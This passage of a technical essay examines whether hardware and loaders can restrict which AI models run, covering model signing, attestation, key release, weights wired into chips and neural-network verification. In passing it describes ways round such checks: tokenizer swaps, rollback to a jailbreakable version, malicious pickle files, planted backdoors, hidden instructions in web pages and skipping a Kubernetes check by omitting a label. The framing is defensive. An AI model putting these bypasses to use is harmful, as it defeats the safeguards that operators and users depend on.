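Liu and Tsai tried this on four collections whose publishers had disclosed most of what they did. They could not reproduce any of the standard four-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight target files came out identical on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. One detail was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. The other, which mattered only for some models, was the exact recipe for compressing each array of weights.

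So if converters publish their settings, an approver could accept a quantised copy on the evidence of its original. This would ease some of the paperwork that an allowlist creates. But the MMLU scores suggest that the original's test results would not carry over to the copy. Liu and Tsai also leave out attacks in which someone designs the original weights so that an honest conversion turns them into a harmful model. Repeating the conversion would then reproduce the harmful file exactly.

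### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A signature over the weights alone would leave a model open to tampering, because the model also needs a configuration file and a tokenizer, the table that assigns a number to each word fragment. Someone who swapped the entries for "allow" and "deny" in that table could reverse the model's answers without changing the weights.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard that covers all of these files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signer first makes a manifest, which is a list of the files with a hash for each, and then signs the list. For a small model it would have this form:

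manifest = (configuration, h1), (tokenizer, h2), (weights part 1, h3), (weights part 2, h4)

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the whole model fails verification. The manifest and signature are in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model or devise a new signing method for each file format.

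CoSAI gives several reasons for using a single signed list. If each part were signed separately, users would have to collect and check each signature, and the parts could become mismatched. An attacker might combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. A list also lets a computer hash several files in parallel, and lets someone who needs only some of the files check just those.

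The standard accepts ordinary long-lived keys, but its developers recommend Sigstore. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, so an employee who secretly signs a rogue model in the company's name leaves a trace that others can find. A boot ROM would probably need long-lived keys, because checking a Sigstore signature generally means contacting outside services, and a machine that has just powered on may have no network connection.

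### Who signs and who checks

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on 4 April 2025, after about a year of work led by Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. The announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), recommended signing a model during training and checking the signature every time somebody uses the model, including when somebody uploads it to a sharing site or another team trains it further. The formal specification followed within months.

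Companies have adopted the first half of that advice more readily than the second. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and a customer can verify one by installing a tool, downloading the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and running a command. IBM signed the versions of its Granite 4.0 models that it put on Hugging Face. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives similar verification instructions for newer Granite models and describes the feature as experimental. Google tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its model-sharing site. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signs each model during upload, verifies the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check.

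These arrangements don't prevent anyone from running an unsigned model. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, says in its abstract that companies sign and verify container images (packaged programs for servers) but "almost never" do so for AI models.

Enforcement exists for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across large groups of servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced an add-on that prevents a program from starting unless the model it needs has a valid signature. Sigstore described the add-on as an early version, and it checks only programs that have a particular label when they are created, so omitting the label avoids the check.

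In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposed a stricter version for KServe, a popular system for running models on Kubernetes. KServe itself would check each model it downloads, which would add almost no time if it hashed the data as they arrived. In "enforce" mode, a missing signature would count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. In "warn" mode, KServe would raise an alert but still start the model. Kliukovkin considers "warn" mode useful for a company adopting signatures but worthless as a security control. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he published the paper.

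Both designs assume that whoever runs the servers is honest. They protect a company from a hacked download site, but the company can turn them off at any time. A check that starts from a boot ROM could bind the company too, which current signing tools are not designed to do.

### Whose claims to trust

CoSAI builds its account around what it calls the claimant model. A producer makes a signed claim about a model, and each user decides whether to trust that producer before checking the signature. If the claim turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting whoever made it. CoSAI distinguishes three types of claim:

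- An integrity claim has the form "model X has this hash".
- A provenance claim states how somebody made model X and from what.
- A property claim states something else about model X, such as its score on a test.

A signature on a claim about a model proves only who attested to the claim, not whether the claim is true. A company could configure its loader to run only models for which a named auditor has signed a property claim, such as a passing score on a dangerous-capabilities test. The loader would then be enforcing a safety rule, but the rule's effectiveness would depend on whether the auditor had tested well and reported honestly.

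CoSAI's remedy for false claims suits companies that deal with each other repeatedly, since a supplier that lies will lose business. It helps less where a single bad release could do serious damage, because users would withdraw their trust only afterwards. A compulsory gate also moves the decision about whom to trust from users to the manufacturer. CoSAI wants users to choose their own policies so that they can react quickly when a supplier gets hacked, but a public key in a boot ROM is set at the factory.

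Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate at which a company would check claims about outside files before admitting the files to its own systems. Training claims would record a model's data, code and settings. Release claims would record details such as its file format, whether it includes program code, and the results of scans and basic tests. Signatures would tie these claims to the model's hash, so nobody could attach them to a different model.

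The gate can allow a model, block it or quarantine it. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code while loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the company then loads the model in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact the internet, the gate can block the model. Quarantine gives people time to investigate, but a loader can't wait for them while starting a machine, so it would have to block a doubtful model.

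Tan and colleagues don't claim that the gate would make models safe. They write that "integrity checks alone cannot rule out behavior-level compromise such as backdoors". They plan to test the gate on models with planted backdoors and incomplete provenance. Their four-page position paper has no results yet, so there is no evidence of how many bad models the gate would stop or how many good ones it would hold up.

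### Recording instead of refusing

A machine can also let everything start and keep an honest record of it. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register in a security chip. Software can't write a value of its own choosing into this register. It can only extend the existing value, according to the rule

R(new) = H(R(old), H(next stage))

where H is the hash function. If the register starts at 0 and the machine starts firmware F and then kernel K, the final value is H(H(0, H(F)), H(K)). A machine that started an altered kernel would end up with a different value. The altered kernel couldn't cover its tracks, because its hash went into the register before it began to run, and nobody can feasibly find a further entry that would bring the register back to the approved value.

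Measured boot relies on the boot ROM to make the first measurement. If an attacker could replace the boot ROM, the replacement could record the hash of the approved firmware and then start different code. Measured boot therefore needs a trustworthy first program as much as secure boot does, even though that program never has to block code from running.

An outside party can read the record remotely through attestation. The party sends the machine a random number, and the security chip signs the number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The outside party then checks the signature and compares the value with the ones it accepts. The random number prevents an altered machine from reusing a report signed before the alteration.

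The same method can cover a model's outputs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup, then signs reports that tie each output to that hash and to its inputs. *KNOX* (2026) does the same for several models that work together on a task, so an operator can't replace one of them without detection.

Reporting lets someone other than the machine's owner set the standard. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a hypothetical public agency that uses a model to help assess funding applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, the scoring rubric, the instructions to the model and the runtime. An independent verifier later compares the hardware's report with that list. The model can stay secret, and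 the agency can't change its criteria afterwards without people noticing.

If a model turns out to be dangerous, an outside verifier can also remove it from its list of approved models that day, without changing the machine. But a report has an effect only if someone requests it and can withhold something when the report is unacceptable.

### Releasing the key

For secret models, the thing to withhold is the model itself. Its owner can encrypt the weights and give the key only to machines that produce an acceptable report. In a typical design, the exchange goes as follows:

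1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them to the other party, who can't use them yet.
2. An enclave on that party's machine generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the enclave's measurements and its public key.
4. The owner checks the report. If the measurements match approved software, the owner encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
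5. The enclave decrypts first the key and then the weights, inside protected memory.

The signed report must include the public key. Otherwise the machine's operator could forward a genuine report from an approved enclave, attach their own public key and receive the key to the weights.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, demonstrated this kind of protection in 2023 with the start-up Mithril Security. In their scenario, the owner of a powerful model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on the borrower's own computers. The owner wants to prevent copying of the weights, track how much the model is used, and be able to shut it off. The demonstration software did all three with an Intel enclave. The two organizations cautioned that it wasn't ready for real use, because it ran on ordinary processors, which are slow for large models, and because some known attacks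 on the hardware still needed countermeasures.

By September 2026, major vendors were recommending the idea to customers. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* covers models in places such as factories, hospitals and vehicles, where an attacker may have physical access to the machine. Microsoft asks for two checks before anyone releases weights or passwords to such a machine. Attestation shows whether the machine is running approved software, and provenance shows whether the model and its other components came from a trustworthy source. Both are needed because approved software can still load a poisoned model, and provenance doesn't show whether the machine has been hacked. Microsoft also treats each release as a lease that expires when new reports no longer match the approved state.

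A common format for the release conditions is still at an early stage. The company OPAQUE has published one called the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the manifest keeps the release conditions beside the model. However, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that the manifest's public demonstration used synthetic reports rather than reports from real chips.

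The gate in a GPU would let a machine run only approved models. Key release instead confines a secret model to approved machines, whose owners can still run other models elsewhere. It has no effect on open weights, because anyone can already download them unencrypted.

### Harms that identity checks stop, and harms they miss

Identity checks are very good at catching models that were swapped or altered after signing. If someone hacks a sharing site and replaces a model, or edits the weights in storage, the hashes won't match. But the protection begins only at signing, and Google says its guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the systems used for training. CoSAI advises producers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter the model before its release.

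A signature check alone doesn't prevent rollback. Suppose a developer signs version 1 of a model, discovers that a simple trick defeats its safeguards, and signs a repaired version 2. An attacker who controls the storage can put version 1 back, and its signature is still valid. As Kliukovkin puts it, a signature proves "provenance, not intent". The machine can prevent the swap by requiring one exact hash or a minimum version number, but somebody has to update that requirement with each release. A boot ROM can't store the update, so the machine would need some other protected memory that an attacker couldn't set back.

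Identity checks don't stop harms that were present before the model was signed. If someone poisons the training data and the developer unknowingly signs the result, every later check will confirm that users have received the poisoned model intact. Scanning and testing may find the problem first, although some backdoors may be impossible to find even with full access to the weights. A model can also be dangerous without tampering, if its developer made it good at something harmful and knowingly signed it.

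A verified model can still receive harmful inputs, such as a request for help with a crime or a web page with hidden instructions that turn it against its user. These inputs don't change the weights, so a hash can't detect them. For this reason, Microsoft recommends a program outside the model that permits only listed actions, limits how often the model can take them, and provides passwords only for actions it has approved. Microsoft also advises independent approval for actions that can't be undone.

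## The case that the comparison fails because a model is data

Secure boot is useful on a phone because the approved programs largely determine what the phone does. On an AI server they determine very little, and this is a more basic objection than the limits of signatures. It has three steps:

1. Secure boot verifies programs, meaning the instructions that a processor executes.
2. On an AI server, the last program in the chain is the inference runtime, and what it computes depends on the weights it reads.
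3. A server can therefore pass every check up to and including the runtime and still behave in almost any way.

A machine can also hash the weights, as the signing tools do. But someone has to add that check to the runtime, and secure boot works without it.

### One program, two functions

A neural network with a single learned number is enough to show the problem. This one is a threshold unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1. The learned number is b, and the whole program is one line:

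output 1 if x1 + x2 + b > 0, otherwise output 0

| x1 | x2 | Sum with b = −1.5 | Output | Sum with b = −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With b = −1.5, the unit computes AND, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With b = −0.5, it computes OR, because a single 1 is enough. Suppose the unit controls a safe and its inputs are the approvals of two managers. Both managers must approve to open the safe if b = −1.5, but either can open it alone if b = −0.5. The program is byte-for-byte identical in both cases, so its hash and signature are too, and secure boot would accept it either way.

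Hashing b as well would reveal a change to it, but not whether the change altered the function. Any b above −1 and no higher than 0 gives OR, and any b above −2 and no higher than −1 gives AND. Moving b from −0.5 to −0.6 therefore changes the hash but not the function, while moving it from −0.99 to −1 also turns OR into AND.

The same thing happens at a much larger scale in a chip design that Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*. They build the structure of one small language model into the circuits and leave the weights loadable. They have trained separate sets of weights for different jobs, including one that screens prompts and replies for harmful content and one that operates software tools. Both have a 4-billion-weight version for the same chip. Loading the second set in place of the first would turn a safety filter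 into an agent without changing the hardware.

### Interpreters

Ordinary computers have had this gap for decades. An interpreter is a program that reads another program as text and carries out its instructions. Python is one, and every web browser contains another for the JavaScript in web pages. A laptop can verify its firmware, its kernel and its copy of Python, and Python will still run an unverified script that arrived by email. The processor has executed only approved instructions, because the script is a file that Python reads.

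Likewise, a verified inference runtime runs any weights it can read, unless its developers have written it to refuse some of them.

Engineers handle unverified scripts in two ways. The first is to require that the script be signed too. Windows administrators can set PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language, to refuse unsigned scripts, and a runtime can likewise check the signature on a model's weights. The second is to let any script run but limit what it can do. Browsers run scripts from unknown sources in a sandbox that keeps them away from the user's files. Microsoft's advice to put a separate program between a model and its tools takes the second approach, which doesn't require knowing what the model is.

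Weights are less dangerous than scripts in one respect. A Python script can delete files by itself, while weights only turn numbers into other numbers, and a person or another program has to act on the result. That protection shrinks when the runtime passes the output straight to a program that executes commands, as happens in AI agents. The weights then have roughly the powers of a script, but reading them doesn't show what they will do, and Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights".

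The gap persists mostly because people want it. A copy of Python that ran only approved scripts would be useless to most programmers, and many researchers would find a runtime limited to approved weights just as useless. So the interpreter argument doesn't prove that a gate for weights is impossible, but it does show that one would be a new restriction on what owners can do, which secure boot alone doesn't impose.

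### What an accelerator can recognise

An owner who dislikes the restriction may replace the runtime. Putting the check in a general-purpose accelerator instead is difficult because the accelerator receives arrays of numbers and instructions to multiply and add them, and nothing marks an array as a model's weights. The arithmetic doesn't identify a language model either, because weather simulations and film effects also involve large amounts of it.

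A list of approved hashes doesn't solve the problem at this level. The runtime may convert, split or rearrange the numbers before sending them, so the arrays that reach the chip may not match any file. A programmer can also replace one array with two that add up to it, multiply the input by each, and add the results to get the original answer.

The chip could try to recognise the workload from how it behaves. Nvidia tried this in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. According to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, its limiter first appeared that February and held cards to about half their potential speed when they mined Ethereum.

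Nvidia accidentally disabled the first version of its mining limiter by releasing a driver without it. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* adds that NiceHash, a mining-software company, recovered 70% of full mining performance in August 2021 and eventually all of it on every limited card except two models. NiceHash reached 90% on those two. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the full unlock in May 2022.

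Mining should have been an easy case because all Ethereum miners perform the same published calculation, and Nvidia controlled both the chip and its driver. AI developers, by contrast, use many different model structures and keep inventing new ones.

Nvidia's LHR limiter slowed miners for more than a year, almost until it was no longer needed. Cibean, in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, thought the bypass might not matter much because Ethereum was expected to switch soon to a system without mining. The need for a limiter on AI models would have no such expected end.

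The episode is evidence against guessing what a workload is, but much weaker evidence against checking signatures, which involves no guessing. But a GPU that can't recognise models would have to require a signature for every job, including games and simulations. A chip built for one model structure, like the one Manohararajah and Thangarasa have designed, avoids that difficulty. Anything loaded into it as weights can only be weights, and it does no other work, so its boot software could require a signature on each set of weights without affecting other jobs.

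### The other data that shapes behaviour

Even a runtime that checks its weights reads a good deal else. At least six kinds of data affect what a modern AI system does:

| Data | What it is | When it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers of the main model | As a finished file before start-up |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that modify the main ones | As finished files before start-up |
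| Prompts | The operator's standing instructions and the user's requests | Requests arrive while the model runs |
| Retrieved documents | Web pages, emails or files that the system fetches to help with an answer | The system fetches them during a task |
| Memory | Notes that the system keeps from one conversation to the next | It changes with use |
| Tool descriptions | Text that explains which outside programs the model can call, and how | They arrive when the system connects to a tool, and the tool's owner can revise them |

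Only weights and adapters normally exist as complete files before the machine starts, so only they suit a check in the boot chain. Standing instructions are a partial exception, since an operator can keep them in a signed file. But an approver cannot review a web page that has not been written yet.

Suppose the threshold unit has a third input, x3, so that it outputs 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 + b > 0, and b stays at −1.5. While x3 is 0, the unit computes AND over the two managers' approvals. Setting x3 to 1 has the same effect on the sum as raising b to −0.5, so the unit computes OR instead. Either manager can then open the safe alone, and the hash of b is still correct. Text in a language model's prompt can also change how the model treats everything else it reads, though the effect is far less tidy.

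A signature on the weights therefore covers much, but not all, of what determines a model's behaviour. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible prompt, and they limit what any prompt can get out of it. If the model never learned some piece of chemistry, an attacker can't extract it with clever wording, although a retrieved document might supply it.

### Weights files that contain programs

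Some weights files are partly programs, so the objection that weights are pure data does not hold for them. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the usual way to save a model in PyTorch. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, such as "make a list", "put this number in it" or "call this function with these values". Python carries out these instructions as it loads the file. The function can be almost anything Python can call, so whoever made the file can run a program on the machine of anyone who loads it, before the model is even used. For security purposes, such a file is code, and the usual reasons for verifying code apply to it.

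Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has no place for instructions. A file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. For the original threshold unit, the header would list one array, b, containing one 32-bit number, and four bytes would hold its value. The AND file and the OR file would differ in two bits. Loading either file is harmless, but the OR file lets a single manager open the safe.

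Safe formats have become the default for much of the field. Hugging Face's main library saves models as safetensors unless the user chooses another format. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked the loading of any pickle that calls functions outside a short approved list.

Pickle is still in use in 2026, and Tan and colleagues treat it as a current threat. Their proposed gate could ban it, and they plan to test the gate on malicious files that other researchers collected from Hugging Face.

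A safe file format covers only a model's weights. Some models come with Python code that defines an unusual structure, and a user who accepts that code is trusting its author, just as someone loading a pickle file does. Google also warns that an attacker can alter a model's structure to add behaviour that only particular inputs trigger.

A loader can easily enforce a format rule by reading the header, confirming that the listed arrays fit the file exactly, and rejecting any file that fails. Because this checks the file's contents rather than its identity, it works even on models that nobody has approved. It prevents harm caused by loading the file, but harm the model might do afterwards needs another remedy.

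### Systems that verify data at rest

One reply is that the objection's first step is out of date. Dm-verity, the Linux feature that Tinfoil uses for model weights, checks disk blocks against a hash tree whether they contain programs, fonts or photographs. Android phones use it to protect the operating system's files.

Apple has done something similar on Macs since 2020 with its signed system volume. The operating system is on a read-only part of the disk, with a hash for every file and one root hash, signed by Apple, that covers them all. On recent Macs, the bootloader verifies that signature before starting the kernel. The system then checks the files' contents as it reads them, so an altered icon fails just as an altered program does. The owner's documents change all the time, so they are on a separate volume that the signature doesn't cover.

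The same division would suit an AI server, with weights and adapters on the signed volume and prompts, memory and retrieved documents on the unsigned one. But signing protects only the contents of the signed volume, so an ordinary runtime could still read different weights from the unsigned volume or from a newly attached disk.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can cover that case because its rules apply to files on any disk. When a program opens a file that the rules cover, the kernel hashes the file. It can then record the hash, as measured boot does, or check it against a stored hash or signature and deny access if the check fails. The rules can cover only programs, or every file that a particular user account reads. An administrator could give the runtime its own account and prevent that account from reading any unsigned file.

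If the approver builds those rules into a signed kernel and gives the owner no way to change them, the owner can't remove them without making the kernel fail secure boot. But a runtime that fetches weights over the network straight into memory never opens a file for IMA to check, so the runtime still has to be approved.

These systems show that secure boot can cover data as well as programs. Extending the chain from the ROM to the weights would take some engineering, but no new principle. The other half of the objection, which these systems don't resolve, is about what an approval means. When Apple signs a font, its engineers have a fairly complete idea of what the font can do. Someone who signs a model's weights has seen how the model answered some test questions, but is also approving its answers to all other questions.

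### Wiring the model into the chip

A more drastic reply is to stop storing the weights as data. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes treating them "not as data, but as physical circuit topology".

Suppose a weight is 0.375. An ordinary chip fetches the number from memory and sends it and the input to a multiplier of about 250 logic gates, which can multiply any pair of numbers. Because 0.375 is 1/4 + 1/8, a chip made for this one weight can instead add two shifted copies of the input. Shifting the input's binary digits two places to the right divides it by 4, and shifting them three places divides it by 8. For an input of 8, that gives 2 + 1 = 3. Shifting only requires connecting the wires differently, so the circuit needs just one adder of 16 gates. The chip doesn't store 0.375 in memory, so software can't overwrite the weight.

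Other designs store the weights in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory sets with the masks, or stencils, that it uses to print the chip's layers. In *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026), each weight is −1, 0 or +1, and one transistor represents it by connecting to a positive line, a negative line or neither. DEC's 1971 diode card worked on much the same principle, with 512 places for a connection instead of billions.

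Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has built such a chip, the HC1. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model from July 2024. Willison (2026) covered its launch on 20 February 2026 in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*. Taalas says the chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors. At 17,000 tokens a second for one user, a 500-word answer takes about 0.04 seconds.

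In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Bajic says that speed is nearly ten times that of the best alternative. He says the company can turn a model it has never seen into a chip in two months. Pai notes that a new model requires changing only two of the HC1's masks.

In September 2025, five months before the launch, Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote in *BitROM* (2025) that a 7-billion-weight Llama in this kind of memory would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon, an area larger than one and a half sheets of A4 paper. Taalas fitted a slightly bigger model into about 8 square centimetres by using a different design and storing each weight in 3 or 6 bits.

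AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to acquire Taalas and would include Taalas's technology in its accelerator plans. According to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026), it was still unclear in late November how AMD would combine the technology with its other products.

Larger models are harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, calculated that the obvious way to wire in GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, would require $6 billion worth of masks. Their alternative exploits the fact that a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. If the inputs 3, 5 and 2 have weights 4, 4 and 1, then

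4 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 4 × (3 + 5) + 1 × 2 = 34.

The chip can therefore send all the inputs that share a weight to the same place, add them up and multiply the sum by that weight once. The weights exist only in how the wires are routed, and most of the masks can be the same for all 16 chips. Liu and colleagues estimate the one-off costs at $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change of weights.

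Small devices have tighter limits on space. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier design, ROMA, that would run an 8-billion-weight Llama at more than 20,000 tokens a second. ROMA's chip would be about five times the size of an iPhone's main processor. TOM uses a smaller model and needs 5.33 watts.

| Design | Model in the chip | Tokens per second | Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, Taalas | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 for one user | One chip of 815 mm², in use |
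| Hardwired-Neurons, Liu and colleagues | GPT-oss 120B | 249,960 in total | 16 chips totalling 13,232 mm², design only |
| TOM, Guan and colleagues | BitNet 2B | 3,306 at peak | Design only |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture, Li | Llama 2 7B | 10 to 20 with a laptop's processor | 8 chips totalling 3,680 mm², design only |

The speeds aren't directly comparable, since the designs run different models under different loads, and only the HC1's comes from a working chip.

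### Which model is in the chip

Wiring the weights into the chip prevents anyone from altering them later, but makes it harder to confirm what they were originally. The HC1's weights differ from those Meta published because Taalas compressed them, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tried to measure the loss by sending the openings of public documents to Taalas's online service and comparing its choices of token with those of the original model and 35 compressed versions. They estimated that the chip is 14.6% worse than the original at predicting text, roughly level with models of 1.7 billion weights. They work for Exstill, a would-be competitor, though they also say the HC1 may be slightly better than the models their own first chip would run.

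Test results for the published Llama therefore wouldn't establish how safe the HC1 is. Auditors would have to test the chip itself, although one thorough test could cover every chip made from the same masks.

They would also want evidence that the factory had printed the right model. Pai's compiler, which turns a downloaded model into a mask pattern, records a hash for each block of the pattern, so an auditor could compare the design with the approved weights before manufacture. If the weights aren't already three-valued, the compiler converts them only when the user explicitly asks, because conversion can change the model slightly. When Pai converted a higher-precision release of Microsoft's BitNet, about 32 million of the 2.1 billion weights differed from those in Microsoft's own three-valued version. Pai has submitted a small test chip for manufacture and expects it in 2027.

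### What a wired model still loads

The designers of these chips deliberately leave some behaviour adjustable. The HC1 and the designs by Guan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues all accept adapters. Guan and colleagues expect to replace the wired model only about once a year, and they want to use adapters in the meantime to correct its errors and work around manufacturing defects. But adapters can also weaken a model's safeguards, so approving a wired model means little without a signature check on its adapters. Adapters are small enough that hashing them takes almost no time.

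Prompts still arrive as data too. A model stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Pai describes the cache as the one part that "no amount of area converts into masks". It has to be writable because its contents depend on what the user types. Retrieved documents, tool descriptions and remembered notes normally enter the model as text in the prompt, too.

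Li's design leaves even more to software. The chip performs only the multiplications that involve weights. An ordinary computer turns text into tokens, stores the KV cache, works out how each token relates to the earlier ones, and picks the next token. Anyone who controls that computer could swap entries in the token table or discard every refusal, so the computer would need its own verified chain.

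Wired chips also have no effect on other hardware. An HC1 can't run an unapproved model in place of its own, but the GPU next to it still can. The companies interested in wired models have aims other than blocking unapproved models. Taalas sells speed and low cost, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) presents burned-in weights as the most radical way for developers to protect their models from copying.

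## Whether a fixed test can tell safe parameters from unsafe ones

Apart from the rules on file formats, the checks described so far only identify the file being loaded. A more ambitious design would have the loader examine the weights and determine whether the model is safe, so that nobody would have to approve it beforehand.

A fixed test is easy to write for the threshold unit that guards the safe. The unit has only four possible inputs, so the loader can run them all and refuse any value of b that lets one manager open the safe alone. The test needs no signature, and it gives the right answer even for a file nobody has seen before.

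A test in a boot ROM would have to be short and work on models that don't exist yet. People who doubt that anyone could write such a test for a large model often cite Rice's theorem (1953).

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice studied properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. "Never prints the combination of the safe" is one such property. A loader can easily check whether a program is shorter than a megabyte or has an approved hash, because those are properties of the file.

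The proof builds on a result of Alan Turing's from 1936, that no procedure can tell for every program P and input w whether P will ever stop when it runs on w. Suppose somebody had a perfect safety test. Take any program known to be unsafe, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs P on w and throws away the result.
2. It runs the unsafe program.

If P never stops, Q never reaches step 2 and is harmless. If P stops, Q is unsafe. A perfect safety test could therefore determine whether P stops by testing Q. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no perfect safety test exists.

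The argument relies on a program that might run forever. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and accepts prompts of limited length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle a tester could try them all, as with the threshold unit. But Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 5 × 10^81 possible prompts of just 16 tokens, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. An exhaustive test is therefore impossible in practice, although Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

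(The theorem comes closer to applying when a model works as an agent that writes notes to a disk and reads them back. With unlimited disk space, such a system could carry out any computation at all. Real disks are finite, though that is little comfort to a tester.)

The theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but it still allows one that sometimes returns "don't know" and is right the rest of the time. A loader that accepted only models the test found safe would never start an unsafe one, and its usefulness would depend on how many safe models it rejected.

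### Proving a property of a small network

Researchers who build such tests call them verifiers. Most of their work concerns networks of ReLUs, units that output max(0, x). The hidden units in the blocklist example are ReLUs, so that network can show how a verifier works. Let a and b each lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

h1 = max(0, 3a − b)

h2 = max(0, a + 2b)

output = 2·h1 + 5·h2

Suppose the safety requirement is that the output never exceeds 20. Trying inputs one at a time can't prove this, because there are infinitely many. A verifier instead calculates bounds over whole ranges of inputs. h1 and h2 can each be at most 3, since that is the largest possible value of both 3a − b and a + 2b, so the output is at most 2·3 + 5·3 = 21. This bound is too high to prove the requirement. But the output can't actually reach 21, because h1 reaches 3 only when b is 0 and h2 only when b is 1.

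The verifier therefore splits the problem in two:

- If b is at most 0.5, then h1 is at most 3 and h2 is at most 2, so the output is at most 16.
- If b is at least 0.5, then h1 is at most 2.5 and h2 is at most 3, so the output is at most 20.

Every input falls into one case or the other, which proves the requirement. (The true maximum is 19.) The best current verifiers are based on this method, called branch and bound.

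Larger networks may need a great many splits. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

There is probably no shortcut that always works. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it among thousands of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the type called 3-SAT, someone must choose true or false for each of many variables so as to satisfy a long list of clauses, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

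max(0, x2 − x1 − x3)

outputs 1 if the choices break that clause and 0 if they satisfy it. A network with one such unit for each clause can add up their outputs, and the total is 0 only for a solution to the whole puzzle. (A few extra units rule out values between 0 and 1.) So a verifier that could always say quickly whether the total can reach 0 would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and some networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks of 300 ReLUs from ACAS Xu, an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Those networks are now a standard benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 competing programs settled all 186 questions about them, many within three seconds.

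### The size of network that verifiers handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Each property to be proved was that small changes to certain pixels could not alter the label VGG-16 gave a picture. Some properties covered changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 is about 58 times as large as VGG-16.

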